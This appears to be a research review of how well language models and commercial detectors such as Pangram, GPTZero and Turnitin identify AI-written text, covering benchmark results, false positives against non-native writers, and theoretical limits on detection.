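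Bradley Emi, a co-author of this study, works at Pangram, and the company supplied credits. The main finding does not favor Pangram, since a general model now does the same job, and GPT-6.1 Sol does it for $27 per 1,000 documents against $376 at Pangram's list price. The connection matters more where the study treats Pangram's verdicts as correct, as with the November news. Pangram's "AI" label has some outside support, since it flagged none of 495 human passages in a test by the research group Epoch AI. Its "human" label is less certain, because AI text that imitates real authors sometimes gets past detectors.

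### Can a model now recognise its own work?

Desai and colleagues also asked five models which AI had written a text, without giving them a list to choose from. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It relied partly on small stylistic habits in the texts. The stronger detectors associated GPT with curly quotation marks, Gemini with a mix of curly and straight ones, and Claude with spaces around dashes.

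But Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It also attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot had trained its models on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. So the best models can often recognize the style of their own company's models, which most of those in *Know Thyself?* could not do. But because they rely on style, they will misattribute a rival's text if its style is similar.

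### Have newer models simply read more AI text?

Both n8programs and Desai and colleagues suggest that they have. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned mostly from text that people wrote before chatbots were common, while later models learned from a web that contained a lot of AI writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated.

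GPT-4's jump to 85% with eight examples is the best evidence for this explanation, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught the model to tell the passages apart. n8programs found that results without examples kept improving from one generation to the next, while results with examples changed little after GPT-5.1. That pattern makes sense if training on newer text helps later models in the same way that examples helped GPT-4.

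Other results from Desai and colleagues also fit. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models from 2026. The older models had had time to leave traces online. Similarly, when the authors were human, Fable 5.2 identified the Reddit username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none.

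This evidence doesn't separate the effect of exposure to AI text from that of general ability, because newer models have more of both. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between general capability and getting both prose and ideas right. Neither they nor n8programs ran the direct test, which would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with AI text and one without. Exposure probably explains much of the improvement on plain AI prose. Whether it explains the improvement on ideas is less clear, because structured reasoning made such a difference there to GPT-6.1 Sol.

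If exposure to AI writing is the main cause, GPT-3.5 probably did well on human text in 2023 because its training data contained too little AI writing, which skewed its answers toward "human".

### A short story and a conversation

In May 2026 critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but the accusation came to nothing. Many people mocked *Granta*, which had published the story, for asking Claude whether an AI had written it. Desai and colleagues comment that *Granta* was "not naive, but just a few months early".

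That seems fair on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7, released the month before the accusation, correctly judged the prose of 84% of their 860 documents, compared with 92% for Fable 5.2 in November. Claude's opinion in May was therefore some evidence, unlike ChatGPT's in Texas three years earlier, but it was weak support for an accusation against one person, particularly as n8programs found false positives of several per cent on hard passages in June.

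Models may also do much worse when they have to judge a conversation partner. A news report in October 2026 described a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. However, Desai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Choi, Li and colleagues in which models reliably recognised conversation partners from their own family, as well as well-known models from other families, such as GPT and Claude.

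Judging a document is easier in several respects than judging a chat partner. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751 words, while a chat message may be a single line, and short texts are harder to classify. Their prompt also states that the author may be an AI and requires the model to examine the evidence. A chatbot in a conversation usually has another task, and may never consider whether its partner is an AI unless somebody raises the question. The partner can also adapt to what the chatbot writes, or follow instructions to pass as human. But the chatbot can ask its partner questions, which a reader of a document can't do.

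The count of three could also come from label skew. Knowing how often the chatbots called a human participant an AI would help settle that.

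## How detectors built for the purpose perform

The best prompted models now match a leading trained detector on plain AI prose. That would have been a modest achievement in 2023, when the available detectors missed much of ChatGPT's writing and sometimes flagged human writing. A teacher who used one then got only slightly more reliable results than by asking ChatGPT.

### Two ways to build a detector

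OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a typical trained detector. OpenAI further trained a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. The detector scores each new text using features its developers did not specify. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram's chief executive calls the company's detector essentially a black box, because nobody can explain in detail why it flags a particular text.

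A statistical detector instead measures how predictable a text is. It runs the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The usual summary of these probabilities is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word i | all earlier words) ]

Here N is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in the text, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. For a less predictable sentence with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words.

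Language models write by picking probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and a simple detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also uses "burstiness", or how much the perplexity varies over the text. DetectGPT, a research method from 2023, makes small changes to a text and checks whether the changes make it less probable, as they usually do when a model wrote the original.

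Watermarking differs from both methods because the generator itself plants a hidden statistical pattern in its text, which a matching detector then looks for.

### The tests of 2023

OpenAI released its classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones. It was therefore about 2.9 times as likely to flag an AI-written text as a human-written one, which makes a flag weak evidence. OpenAI warned users not to rely on it as their main basis for a decision, and called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. On 20 July it withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy".

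Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, tested 14 tools that spring. Nine researchers each supplied six documents. Each wrote one in English and one in another language, then machine-translated the second. ChatGPT generated the other four. The researchers edited one of these by hand and ran another through a paraphrasing program. The human texts had never been online, so no model could have been trained on them.

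Turnitin was the most accurate tool, classifying 76% of the 54 documents correctly. It scored 81% on a more lenient scale that gives partial credit for near misses, and no other tool reached 80% on any scale. On average, the tools correctly identified 94% of the documents written by people in English, about two thirds of the unedited ChatGPT texts and 30% of the hand-edited ones.

Most of the tools therefore tended to classify text as human-written, as GPT-3.5 did. Content at Scale, which Weber-Wulff and colleagues call "completely useless", correctly identified all 18 human documents but none of the 36 by ChatGPT.

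GPTZero was the exception, flagging three of the nine human documents in English and six of the nine machine-translated ones. It also flagged 33 of the 36 AI documents, so about a fifth of its flags were wrong. The paper mistakenly gives this share as half, which is the share of human documents that GPTZero flagged.

False alarms were much more common in another study from the same spring. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5% on average.

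Perplexity may explain the difference. Someone with a limited vocabulary tends to use common words in common patterns, which a language model can easily predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false positive rate fell to about 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 57%. Flagging a simplified essay was arguably no longer a mistake, since an AI had reworded it. But the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after an AI had reworded them, so they must have been responding to word choice more than to authorship.

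Four of these detectors were also in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' test, which ran in the same month. In that test, three of them (Crossplag, ZeroGPT and OpenAI's older detector for GPT-2 text) flagged none of the nine human documents in English, yet each flagged at least 18 TOEFL essays. Most of the nine documents' writers worked in countries where English is not the main language, but they were academics and probably had larger vocabularies than the TOEFL candidates. This suggests that plain wording triggered the false alarms, rather than the writers' being non-native speakers as such. It also means that a detector's tendency to favor one label, human or AI, can change with the texts, as GPT-4's did between TuringBench and the other human collections.

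### What the best detectors do now

Two years later, the best commercial products made far fewer mistakes. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero with an open-source detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output. The two University of Chicago researchers declare no conflicts of interest. They collected 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 1,992 passages of similar length.

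Their main comparison uses a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. They adjusted each detector's threshold to meet the cap and then counted the AI texts it missed. This largely removes label skew, since every detector has to meet the same cap. The table gives the range of misses across the four generators.

| Detector | AI text missed at a 0.5% cap | AI text missed at a 1% cap |
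|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Open-source detector | over 99% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the stricter cap on false positives while still catching nearly all the AI text. GPTZero's 100% miss rate under that cap makes it look worse than it is. It wrongly flagged 14 of the human passages (0.71%) at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, so it could apparently meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With five fewer false positives, it would have met the cap and caught at least 97% of the AI text.

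The test was fairly easy in one respect, because about half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and a detector could distinguish these from a chatbot's writing by their age alone. Some are in prose so old-fashioned that an excerpt contains no full stop. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds on the passages they used for testing, which inflates every detector's measured accuracy. Very short texts were harder, and Pangram flagged 2.5% of human restaurant reviews under 50 words as AI-generated.

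Epoch AI's 2026 test used newer generators, passages of about 500 words, and each detector's default verdict. It included both AI text from a plain request and AI text that imitates a particular author.

| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
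| The same, fiction only | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still relies on perplexity and burstiness, so a statistical detector can avoid most of the false alarms seen in 2023. Most of Originality.ai's false positives were in fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 passages. Pangram and GPTZero labeled some of the imitations they missed "mixed". If those count as detections, their miss rates on imitations fall to 6% and 9%, respectively.

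Even with no false positives in 495 passages, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because the passages came from only 99 people. They were all established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors are still biased against learners of English. Baidya and colleagues also found that trained detectors can lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text.

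Other products are much worse. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (May 2026), the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten articles it had published in 2022 or earlier through five detectors. Pangram gave every article an AI score of 0%, Originality.ai gave at most 1% and Grammarly at most 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, with four above 50%, and Sidekicker.ai scored every article at 71% or more.

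The test included no AI text, so, as The Decoder points out, it doesn't show how much AI text the detectors miss. Epoch AI's results show this for Pangram and Originality.ai but not for Grammarly. The Authors Guild also argues that detectors cannot tell a skilled writer from a machine, because language models learned from polished human prose. Its own results count against this, since three of the five detectors gave its polished articles low scores.

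Even a detector that rarely flags human writing can misjudge how much of a mixed essay was written by AI. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays with known proportions of AI text through Turnitin. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. It often overstated the AI share in essays that were 15–40% AI-written and consistently understated it in those that were 70–100% AI-written.

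Turnitin replied that its scores do rise with the amount of AI text, and that it doesn't report scores below 20% to avoid unfounded accusations. That rule could explain some of the overstatement, because an essay that is 15% AI can only get no score or a score that is too high. Desai and colleagues' prompted models also had the most trouble with mixed authorship.

Small error rates still matter when an institution checks many texts. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a university that checks 20,000 human-written essays will wrongly flag about 100 of them. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that a tool like Pangram could give a good overview of how much of a newsroom's output is AI-generated, but that they were "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases.

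Suppose a detector flags 12% of a large archive and is known to flag 0.5% of human texts and 90% of AI texts. The true AI share is then (12 − 0.5)/(90 − 0.5), or about 13%. This correction works for the archive as a whole, but it can't identify which of the flagged texts are human-written.

### The theoretical limit

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector, including a prompted one, can perform. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and AI text. For every possible text, there is a probability that a person would write it and a probability that the AI would. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities across all texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

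At any threshold, the share of AI texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. This puts a ceiling on the whole ROC curve, and the area under the ceiling gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 51% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

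The bound also gives the minimum TV needed for a given AUROC. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' best detector reached an AUROC of 0.877 on ChatGPT's news articles, which requires a TV of at least about 0.5.

The theorem alone doesn't make detection hopeless. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that more advanced models will write more like people, which would shrink TV. They support this assumption with experiments on small networks trained on artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2, for which their estimates of TV fell as the models grew. But TV is very hard to estimate for real text, so for GPT-2 they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each word's group, which discards most of the evidence a detector could use. GPT-2 also learned only to continue human text, whereas companies train chatbots further to be useful assistants, which may give them a recognisable style.

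Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one sample. If TV is 0.1, the best AUROC for a single sample is about 0.6. But as the number of independent samples from the same source grows, the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, unless people and the AI write exactly alike. In their formula, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, likewise finds the original conclusion too pessimistic because it doesn't account for the number and length of the texts.

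In one of their experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two passages instead of one. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up may have contributed to the gain.

Detection that relies on many samples suits an investigator, who can collect hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, better than a teacher, who usually has one essay. A longer essay makes detection easier, though Chakraborty and colleagues show that more text is needed when the sentences depend on one another, as they do in an essay. Adding a student's earlier essays helps only if the same author, human or AI, wrote all of them.

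A detector's false positive and false negative rates must add up to at least 1 − TV, so current error rates imply that TV is at least 1 minus their sum. Pangram's results at Jabarian and Imas's 0.5% cap imply a TV of at least 0.99 between their human and AI passages. Its results in Epoch AI's test imply at least 0.90 for text that imitates an author and at least about 0.75 for scientific imitations.

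These figures are estimates from samples of particular collections, so part of the gap may come from the age or subject of the texts. But they make it unlikely that ordinary chatbot prose has become nearly indistinguishable from human writing. The lower figures for imitations fit the theory of Sadasivan and colleagues, who expected detection to be harder when a model mimics particular people.
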